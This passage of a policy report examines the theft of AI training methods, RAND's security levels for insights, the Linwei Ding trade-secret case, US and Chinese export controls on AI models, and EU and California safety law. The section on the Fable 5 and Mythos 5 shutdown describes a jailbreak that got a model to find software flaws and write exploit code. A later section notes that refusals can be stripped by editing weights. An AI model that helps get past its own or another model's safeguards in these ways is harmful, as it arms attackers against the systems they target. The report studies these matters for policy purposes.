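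A decade of better methods may have given someone with a very small budget only a 20-fold gain, which is less than the gain from better computer hardware over the same period. The same methods gave a company with a large cluster a gain of thousands of times. Stealing a pretraining method would therefore most benefit those who could already train a large model.

This makes secrecy less important against criminals but perhaps more important against rich competitors. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that works well at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test, so a company may have to use a great deal of computing to find out which ideas work, while a competitor could be told the answer in one sentence. A list of ideas that failed at large scale could be nearly as valuable, because it would save the competitor from repeating those experiments.

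However, none of this directly measures the value of secret methods. The largest known gains came from methods that were published, the transformer by Google researchers in 2017 and a better balance of model size and data by DeepMind in 2022. Nobody outside the companies knows whether their unpublished methods are nearly as good.

### Methods that competitors found for themselves

Aschenbrenner was right about where the next breakthrough would come from. In late 2024, OpenAI showed that it could use reinforcement learning to train a model to reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to such models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models cost more to run.

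But DeepSeek published a similar approach with its R1 model in January 2025, a few months after OpenAI's demonstration. OpenAI had probably helped by revealing that the approach worked and roughly what the results looked like. Outsiders can see from a reasoning model's behavior that it spends longer on hard problems, a property Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call observability. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

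DeepSeek-V3, the model that R1 builds on, is the usual example of what good methods can do with limited computing. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that V3 and R1 competed with leading American models on several benchmarks, with about a tenth of the compute and budget. That $5.6 million excludes earlier research and failed experiments, and analysts have estimated that DeepSeek spent well over $500 million on hardware, with total server spending of around $1.6 billion. Some of that hardware surely served other purposes. Still, using an established training method costs much less than developing one, which is a good argument for keeping methods secret, although DeepSeek published its own.

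Moonshot AI has done much the same. It says that training Kimi K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as training K2, released a year earlier. Epoch AI's estimate implies a 2.8-fold gain in an average year. So Moonshot, a Chinese company with less access to advanced chips than its American rivals, roughly kept up with the historical trend and then described many of its methods in a technical report. If an American company keeps a similar technique secret, its competitors may already have read about it.

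The gap between the leaders and everyone else also hasn't grown as much as Aschenbrenner predicted. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. In late 2025 the ten best models, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other. The frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so that gap amounted to four or five months of progress. In July 2026, K3 ranked third overall in Moonshot's own comparison, though it lagged far behind in hacking.

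The gaps between companies could be small because companies find the same methods independently, in which case better security would do little to widen them. They could also be small because methods constantly leak from one company to another. In that case, Aschenbrenner was right about the danger, and better security might widen them a lot. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's reports are evidence of real research, but some of the ideas could still have come from elsewhere.

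### Using a model and building new ones

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide algorithmic insights into three kinds, according to the stage at which developers use them.

- Pretraining and training-time insights include new architectures, rules for dividing compute between model size and data, and better ways of cleaning data.
- Post-training insights improve a model after the main training run. An example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind that people prefer.
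- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper to run or get better work out of it. They include ways of compressing the weights and of connecting the model to outside tools.

A stolen training method can't be used immediately like stolen weights, but the thief can use it to build many models. For example, if a competitor had learned about reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it, it could have made every language model it trained from then on easier to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model.

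They add that a thief would still need enough computing power, data and engineers to follow a stolen training recipe, but a thief without these could sell the recipe to someone who has them.

Post-training and inference methods are an important exception, because they often take little computing power to apply. A small team could never repeat Kimi K3's pretraining, but it can download the weights and use a better fine-tuning method on them. The gains can be large, as K3.1 Pro's improvement at hacking showed, though Moonshot used a lot of computing power to achieve that improvement, so a stolen method alone wouldn't have produced it. Still, as open-weight models get better, a small group can do more with a secret method for improving them.

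The contrast between using a model and building one also weakens once a model can do AI research. AI companies already report that their models speed up their work, and a thief who took such a model's weights could use it to develop new methods. To analyze how far this could go, Tadepalli models AI research as a process in which progress feeds back in two ways. More capable AI can do a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient AI gets more of that research done with the same computing power. In this analysis, progress keeps accelerating without extra computing power or people only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other.

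A lasting acceleration occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency improves. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress showed a lasting acceleration, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The simulations don't include theft, but they suggest that a thief with a capable research model and limited computing would still want better methods to get more out of that computing. They also suggest that Aschenbrenner's order of priorities, with secrets first and weights some years later, made more sense in 2024 than it does now that the models whose weights he wanted to protect have begun to arrive.

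### Why methods leak

A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but it can't confine its methods that way, because a method can exist in code, documents, slides for executives and the memories of everyone who has worked on it. The more people who need a method for their work, the more chances it has to leak.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. A complicated training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to steal, but some of the most important insights are very simple. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that the central idea of the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

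The team consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal an insight. They took 38 of these from RAND's earlier list for weights and added six, mainly because people can communicate a method in ways they can't communicate a weight file. The list has nine categories:

- running unauthorized code
- misusing employees' login credentials
- breaking the access control system
- getting around that system
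- attacks specific to AI
- human intelligence, or spying through people
- gaining access to data or networks
- gaining physical access to equipment
- attacks through suppliers

The experts worried most about human intelligence, meaning information gathered from people, including employees who accidentally reveal something in conversation or at a conference. They also thought even amateurs could carry out several of the attacks, because these depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

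### Five security levels for methods

RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. Each includes the measures from the matching weight level and adds others. The main addition is compartmentalization, which means dividing research into separate areas so that one careless or dishonest employee can't reveal all of it.

| Level | Examples of what it adds | What staff would notice |
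|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection, private AI systems for internal tests | Very little |
| ISL2 | Encrypted devices, sharing of sensitive research only with teams that need it | Security training, formal exit procedures |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, monitoring of what passes between them | No personal devices for AI research, software that looks for unusual behavior |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment, approval by two people for the most sensitive material | Remote work only from approved places, strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, reviews of publications |
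| ISL5 | Isolated and shielded buildings, separate suppliers for different compartments | Government clearance or something similar, no remote work on insights, travel restrictions, living quarters on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary data researcher, Dr. Chen, who wants to know how well another team's training recipe works with different data. At ISL1 she can look it up, since any logged-in employee can open any team's files. At ISL3 a member of the other team writes her a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software records the transfer. At ISL4 two people have to approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At ISL5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators, and someone hand-delivers the answer on a storage device.

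This would slow research down. Dr. Chen might have noticed something in the full recipe that its developers had missed, but she will never see the recipe. RAND's experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2, which are mostly good business practice, but disagreed about whether the higher levels are worth the cost. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought that shielded buildings and similar measures were essential against powerful states, while some with ordinary cybersecurity backgrounds doubted it.

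A company can't move to the top levels quickly, either. Suitable buildings and vetted staff can take years to arrange, and some of the measures might require government help. RAND doesn't recommend a level for any particular method and leaves companies to decide which of their insights justify the effort.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-known American prosecution for stealing AI secrets involved Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Prosecutors said Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, and a later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding also founded an AI company in China while still working at Google.

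A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The other seven convictions stood. On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also reports restitution of nearly $190,000. Each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned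 over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Aschenbrenner treated Ding's arrest as a sign of how much AI companies were losing. The case is good evidence that their defenses were weak, because Ding got away with hundreds of files even though the judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). But it is weaker evidence about training methods. The 105 documents that the government considered trade secrets covered how Google designs specialized chips and combines them into supercomputers (Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*). Some of this counts as an algorithmic insight under RAND's definition, which includes techniques for spreading training across many chips, but much of it is hardware design.

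Prosecutors could also show a court exactly which files Ding copied. An employee who remembers a method and explains it to a new employer leaves no such record, and it may be very hard to prove that the new employer didn't think of it independently.

### The costs of secrecy

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, doubts that companies can afford to protect most of their secrets. He notes that people can carry a secret in their heads and pass it on in a sentence or two, and that they often change jobs. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Requiring everyone at these companies to have a security clearance wouldn't work either, because many of their most important researchers are not American citizens.

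Brundage wants the largest efforts to go into protecting weights instead. Brundage argues that secrets are valuable only because someone can use them on computer hardware to produce better weights or get more out of existing ones, and that governments can control hardware more easily than ideas. This argument works well when the thief has no chips, but a competitor with a large cluster can use a stolen method to train its own weights, and guarding the original weights doesn't prevent that. Brundage does accept that some secrets are worth protecting for a while.

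Security also reduces a company's lead. If a company were five months ahead of its nearest competitor and security slowed its research by 10%, it would lose a little over a month of that lead each year. If security slowed its research by half, it would lose six months a year, and the competitor would overtake it within a year. Brundage thinks no company could accept a slowdown that large, and researchers who disliked the restrictions might leave for a competitor that didn't have them.

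Aschenbrenner replies that this is a coordination problem. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown alone falls behind its competitors, but if they all accept it, none of them loses ground to the others. The country would then give up a tenth of its speed to keep the rest of its advances from leaking abroad. This works only if foreign companies depend on what they steal. If they can find most of the methods themselves, as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI seem able to, the slowdown would narrow the country's lead instead of protecting it.

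Safety research would suffer as well. Outsiders can check a safety method, repeat the experiments and find its weaknesses only if someone publishes it. *Deep Ignorance* became useful to other developers because it released its models and described how it filtered the data. Strict compartments could cause similar trouble inside a company, since a safety team that can't see how colleagues trained a model will find it harder to work out why the model misbehaves.

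Safety research is hard to separate from a company's other work, which makes it difficult to publish one and keep the other secret. RAND gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of a method that a competitor would have been eager to steal, but it is also one of the main ways developers get models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. If its inventors had kept it secret, their competitors might have made slower progress, but the models they released would probably have been less safe.

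## What have the United States and China put under export control?

A government can forbid a company to send its AI weights and methods abroad. Governments developed export controls for things like weapons and machine tools. To apply them to AI, a government has to decide which part of an AI system to control and what counts as exporting it. The United States has answered these questions in two different ways since January 2025, and China proposed another answer in October 2026.

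### Published code and the encryption cases

The Export Administration Regulations are the American rules for exporting products with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. With a few exceptions, they don't apply to published software or technology, meaning anyone can get it and is free to share it. An American researcher can therefore post architecture code online without a license, although emailing an unpublished version to a colleague in Beijing might require one.

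Encryption used to be the main exception. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so posting it online could count as exporting arms. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented, along with its source code. The State Department told him he needed a license, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech. In 1999 two of the three judges who heard the government's appeal agreed that requiring a license in advance violated the First Amendment. They reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations.

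Bernstein's case is a weaker precedent than people often assume, because the appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and the government loosened its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs for his students, won a ruling from another appeals court in 2000 that still stands. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that because code also makes computers do things, the government may still regulate it if it has a strong enough reason and doesn't restrict more speech than it needs to.

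The encryption rules were also easy to get around. At one point the State Department let people export a book of printed source code but not a disk with the same code on it. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in books, shipped them to Europe and scanned the pages.

These cases don't settle whether model weights are speech. The judges in Bernstein's case stressed that they were not calling all software expressive, and weights are further from ordinary writing than source code is. At one character per number and 3,000 characters to a page, Kimi K3's weights would fill more than 900 million pages, and nobody would learn anything by reading them. A developer could reply that researchers do study weights and that publishing them is part of scientific exchange. A court that followed Junger's case might accept this and still allow a narrow restriction. For now, the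 exclusion for published material probably protects open-weight developers better than the First Amendment does, but Commerce wrote that exclusion and could amend it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS first put weights under export control with the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. According to Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), the rule required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of very large models. Close allies got exceptions, China and embargoed countries faced the strictest limits, and most other countries faced intermediate ones. Companies had 120 days to prepare.

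Controlling chips and weights together made sense, because a foreign company that could buy enough chips could train its own model and might not need American weights.

The threshold for controlling weights was 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Commerce exempted open-weight models because it judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. This exemption built the test of substitution into the rule and would have automatically covered more closed models as open models improved.

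The threshold had the same weakness as any fixed compute limit. Kimi K3's pre-training took about 10²⁵ operations by the estimate given earlier, a tenth of the threshold. If an American company had trained a closed model with that much compute, it could have sent the weights to most of the world without needing a license under this rule.

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule. It called the requirements burdensome and said they would damage relations with dozens of countries outside the group of close allies. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule. There is therefore no practical evidence about whether export licenses can keep weights from spreading.

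### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Three days later Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a license, without writing a rule for the whole industry. Mayer Brown explains that Anthropic needed a license before it could export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign employees at Anthropic's offices in the United States.

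The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this as recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The UK AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports.

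The government did not publicly explain its concern, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small. According to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify flaws in software. On June 12, Anthropic said it had seen the technique find only a few minor flaws that were already known. On June 30, it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

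The worry behind the order was reasonable. Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath, so someone who got past all of Fable's safeguards could use hacking abilities that Anthropic itself had considered too dangerous for general release. But the Amazon technique doesn't seem to have come close to unlocking those abilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If Anthropic's tests were sound, attackers who could no longer use this technique because of the order could get the same help from a Chinese company.

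Access returned in stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners," their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos. The exemption did not mention Fable. On June 30 Commerce withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable became available worldwide again on July 1. Anthropic had restored Mythos to a group of American organizations and was still negotiating with the government about its other partners.

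In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier to monitor requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised, among other things, to detect security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Anthropic also said it would give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities related to national security.

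None of these terms has much to do with foreigners. Commerce used a law about exports to change a product's safeguards and the way a company releases new models. It got these changes within three weeks, much faster than Congress could have passed a law, but partly because no one had to say what the standard was.

### A model that never left its servers

Customers of Fable 5 receive text, and the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, so using the model is not an export in the ordinary sense. Export law already defines the term slightly more broadly, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States can count as a "deemed" export to that person's country. The order went further, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes it as stretching laws about the transfer of sensitive technology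 to cover the mere use of a model.

Mayer Brown finds two novelties. The first is that Commerce treated the model itself as the controlled item. The Diffusion Rule had covered weights, and its drafters had not addressed whether a whole model counts as "technology". The regulations define technology roughly as the information required to develop, produce or use another product, such as the blueprint for an engine. Lutnick's letter did not identify any product that Fable was required to develop, produce or use. The definition includes the word "models", but that wording dates back to at least 1996 and has nothing to do with AI.

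Treating remote access as an export was also new. BIS had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export as long as the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still has them on its website. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. That is a fair inference, though legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has, to end an argument about it.

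The reasons in the letter were narrower than the order. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities of Fable and Mythos gave the government some factual basis for worrying about those services. But it knows of no precedent for using this ground to require a license for every foreign person in the world, including a Canadian programmer or a British safety tester.

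If Commerce applied the same reasoning generally, any company selling AI over the internet could need licenses for its foreign customers and employees. Mayer Brown also considers a narrower reading, that BIS was concerned only about how these two models could help an attacker. The firm suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria under a temporary export classification, so that developers would know in advance which models worried the government.

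### Objections and the Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a dangerous release, but it wanted Congress to create that power by statute, with a clear and fair process based on technical facts. It also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks (techniques for getting past its safeguards). If one narrow jailbreak were reason enough to withdraw a model, every leading company would have to stop releasing new ones.

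This seems right, but it leaves open how serious a jailbreak has to be. Anthropic has begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find out about. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on added ability, since weaker models could do the same things. A government could use such a scale to decide when to act, although it might not want the companies it regulates to write the scale.

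The government also asked OpenAI to hold back the full launch of GPT-5.6, though it issued no export order. OpenAI agreed and gave early access only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in Washington over the order. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. Its complaint, quoted by The Next Web, called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because competitors would get ahead while its programmers couldn't work. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and to block enforcement during the case. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech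 sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act.

The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act would have been difficult. Under that law, agencies normally have to ask for public comment and courts can overturn arbitrary decisions, but Congress exempted most export control decisions from both provisions. Legion would have had a better chance arguing that export control law never gave Commerce power over remote access, because courts can still sometimes stop an agency that clearly goes beyond its statute.

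The suit ended without a ruling. Legion dropped it after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case had always been about more than Legion, since any company that builds on American AI could face similar disruption. Commerce withdrew the license requirement, but no court has ruled that it can't impose another.

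### China's draft

China has a catalog of technologies that companies need a license to export or cannot export at all, and the government has revised it several times since 2001. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that in July 2026 regulators led by the Ministry of Commerce were asking companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign downloads of model weights and transfers of important training data. Foreigners would still be able to use the models as a service. One aim was to stop Western companies from acquiring China's technology and its most promising start-ups.

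The ministry published its proposal with the Ministry of Science and Technology on October 16, as Announcement No. 48. The proposal would add 40 technologies to the catalog, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. It would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require a license to export the other 26.

China's list for large AI models covers nearly every artifact a developer might hold, including weights, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, architecture and the know-how for optimizing a model. A model falls under the restriction if it crosses any one of three thresholds. The United States has never proposed an export rule that covers so many parts of a model together. The Chinese approach would appeal to someone worried about secret training methods, because a company can't avoid the rule by keeping its weights at home and sending its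 training methods abroad.

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. The training data would therefore determine how the government treats the weights, as they would under the Biosecurity Data Level proposal for models trained on the most hazardous data.

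The ban would also cover AI agents that serve national defense, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Some of the other entries are defined by what a system does. Xie and Huang (2026) give two examples in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua. Companies could not export technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and they would need a license to export technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. A ministry spokesperson told them the government wanted to prevent attacks on sensitive systems and keep AI under human control.

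The spokesperson also said that a company's foreign business counts as an export if it moves restricted technology from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own computers would count. Providing access to the model from China through an app, a website, an online software service or an API (the interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model) would not.

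The ministry seems to care more about whether a foreigner gets control of a full-strength copy of a model than about whether any weights leave China. A company that puts a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad moves the weights out of China, but the ministry considers this fairly low-risk and would offer an automatic license. The rule doesn't cover lightweight versions that run on a local device, even though the device has to hold some weights.

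Open-source releases would also get automatic licenses, which the spokesperson said would let a company export more or less as soon as it files. The same would apply when Chinese companies run their own computing centers abroad, have chips made there or do joint research using foreign resources. Technology already in the public domain, for example through an open-source release or a scientific paper, would not need a license. The spokesperson said most AI technology would remain free to export.

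Chinese companies have had to register some transfers in advance since October 16, under a temporary requirement that applies before the catalog is final, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The public could comment on the rest until November 15. No decision had been widely reported by early December, so the details could still change.

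### What the draft would mean for Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is one of the largest models any Chinese company has released, so it would probably fall into the restricted class if Moonshot AI had kept it closed. But Moonshot published the weights in July, almost three months before the draft. The architecture code and the methods in the technical report are already public too, so a foreign company could keep using all three without anyone in China needing a license.

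K3 doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of "open-source", but people in China, as elsewhere, often use the term for any model whose weights they can download. The ministry's explanation seems broad enough to include K3, since it gives open-source releases and papers as examples of how technology becomes public. A future model with a stricter license would be a harder case, which the final catalog ought to settle.

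Moonshot's training data and anything it left out of the technical report are not in the public domain, so sending them to a foreign partner could require a license even though K3 is free to download. Moonshot could also need a license if it fine-tuned K3 for a foreign bank and installed that unpublished version on the bank's computers. If the bank used that version through Moonshot's API instead, there would be no export.

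If the data included key sensitive national data, the ban would presumably apply instead of the ordinary license. Nothing suggests that K3 was trained on such data, but outsiders can't check. The ministry would have to inspect the data or rely on the company's records.

Moonshot's next open model would need a license under the draft, but it would get one almost automatically. This puts little burden on the company and gives the government notice before the weights become public, which it did not have in July. The ministry that receives the filing can ask questions, or later decide that some models no longer qualify for near-automatic approval. So far there is no sign that the draft has discouraged open releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 5, while the draft was open for comment and the temporary registration requirement was already in force.

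### Controlling access or controlling transfer

| | AI Diffusion Rule | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an unpublished model abroad | License for weights above 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for allies | License | License for restricted models, ban for those trained on protected data |
| Foreigners using the model over the internet | Free | License | Free for restricted models |
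| Publishing the weights | Free | Not addressed | Near-automatic license |
| Sending unpublished training methods abroad | Not covered | Not covered | License for restricted models |
| Outcome | Commerce never enforced it | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days | Comments closed November 15 |

The US order and the Chinese draft restrict almost opposite things. The Commerce Department stopped foreigners from using a model even though its weights were not being transferred. The Chinese ministries would let foreigners use a restricted model as much as they liked, provided that the technology stayed in China or under a Chinese company's control.

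Which approach is better depends on what the government fears. A rule about transfer does nothing to stop a foreign hacker with an account, who needs only the model's answers. A foreign AI company that wants to build its own models would much rather have the weights and the training recipe. China's draft therefore looks better suited to keeping a technological advantage than to preventing misuse, though it mentions both aims. To prevent misuse through an API, the ministry would have to rely on the provider's own safeguards or on another law.

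Controlling access has a great advantage, because Anthropic could shut off Fable on the day it received the letter, whereas nobody can shut off a downloaded copy of K3. But a company that can't tell its users apart can't cut off some of them without cutting off all of them. A narrower order might have required Anthropic to verify identities before restoring access, applied only to users in particular countries, or covered only requests about finding software flaws. The last of these is close to what the new classifier ended up doing.

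Both the Diffusion Rule and China's draft exempt published models. The exemption is hard to argue with for models that are already public, but much less convincing for models that a company is about to publish. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company might have needed a license to send its weights to a single foreign laboratory, but could have posted them online for every laboratory in the world without one. An American company with a model as good at hacking as Mythos would be unwise to rely on this exemption now, because after June, Commerce might send it a letter before it published the weights.

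China's draft would leave API access uncontrolled, which would also allow distillation. A foreign competitor could pay to use a restricted model and train its own model on the answers, and under the draft, as the ministry has explained it, this would not count as technology leaving China.

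## Do safety laws regulate the artifact, the company or the use?

Export rules apply when something crosses a border, but a safety law must also apply within the country. It needs a trigger, which is the fact that brings someone under the law, such as the size of a training run. It must also specify what its duties cover, such as a file, a company's procedures or what a customer does with the product. The trigger and the thing regulated are often different. For example, California's law covers developers based on how much computing they used, but mostly regulates their safety plans.

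### The EU AI Act

Much of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates uses. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for systems used for tasks such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model has no single use, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the EU had to hurriedly revise its draft to deal with generative models. The EU added separate duties for a model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model and puts it on the European market.

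Article 53 has applied to new models since August 2025. The provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, covering the model's design, training and test results. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. The provider also needs a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

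The main rule about training data for these models only requires developers to disclose a summary of it. Under the Commission's template, the summary lists the main datasets and the most heavily used websites. A newspaper can learn from this whether a developer scraped its articles, but a biosecurity inspector would learn little about whether the developer left out dangerous virology papers. Article 53 does not require developers to leave them out.

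Providers of open-source models don't have to write the technical documentation or the information for other companies. To qualify, they must release the model under a license that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and how to use it. They still owe the copyright policy and the data summary because, according to the Act's preamble, publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal what data went into it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a license doesn't count as open-source if some commercial users need a separate agreement, so Kimi K3's license doesn't qualify here either.

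The exemption also does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the provider can contest this and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce the risks it finds. The provider must also report serious incidents and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure.

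By the estimate given earlier, Kimi K3's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 3% short of this threshold. But the Commission also counts post-training and the computing that generates synthetic data, which very likely puts K3 over it. Moonshot would then have to meet the Article 55 duties even though it has published the weights. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make a provider withdraw a model from the European market, but that wouldn't affect people who have already downloaded it.

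In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that mainly concerned the timetable for high-risk systems. The Commission did not propose changing the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to stating which attackers they defend against and to protecting unreleased weights from outsiders and their own staff. The security commitment ends when a company publishes the weights, and it doesn't cover a model less capable than one anybody can download. This second limit is sensible for each model, but every stronger open release reduces the number of closed models that companies have promised to guard.

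Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For K3, the threshold would be about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. This excludes ordinary businesses that fine-tune a model for their own work, but it would also exclude nearly everyone who removes a model's safeguards. The K2-Horizon team's final fine-tuning used only about 2% as many tokens as pre-training, and deleting a model's refusals by editing the weights takes hardly any training.

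### California and New York

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing catastrophic harm. This duty would have covered copies they no longer controlled, including versions that other people had fine-tuned. Responsibility would have passed to the person doing the fine-tuning only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. Open-weight developers objected that they couldn't control what other people did with the weights after release.

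Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Critics had warned that its fixed compute threshold could become obsolete, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025).

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has been in force since January 2026 and requires much less. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes its requirements as mainly disclosure and transparency. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases a new one. If its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, it must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the framework explains how the company handles risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It must also describe how the company protects unreleased weights.

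The company writes this framework itself, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation, including for not following its own framework. A vague framework is therefore safer for the company than a strict one. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the general approach, arguing that governments don't yet know enough to write good technical rules but shouldn't wait until they do, so a law should make companies disclose evidence and let public bodies check it. How well this works depends on how well those bodies check the evidence, and Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

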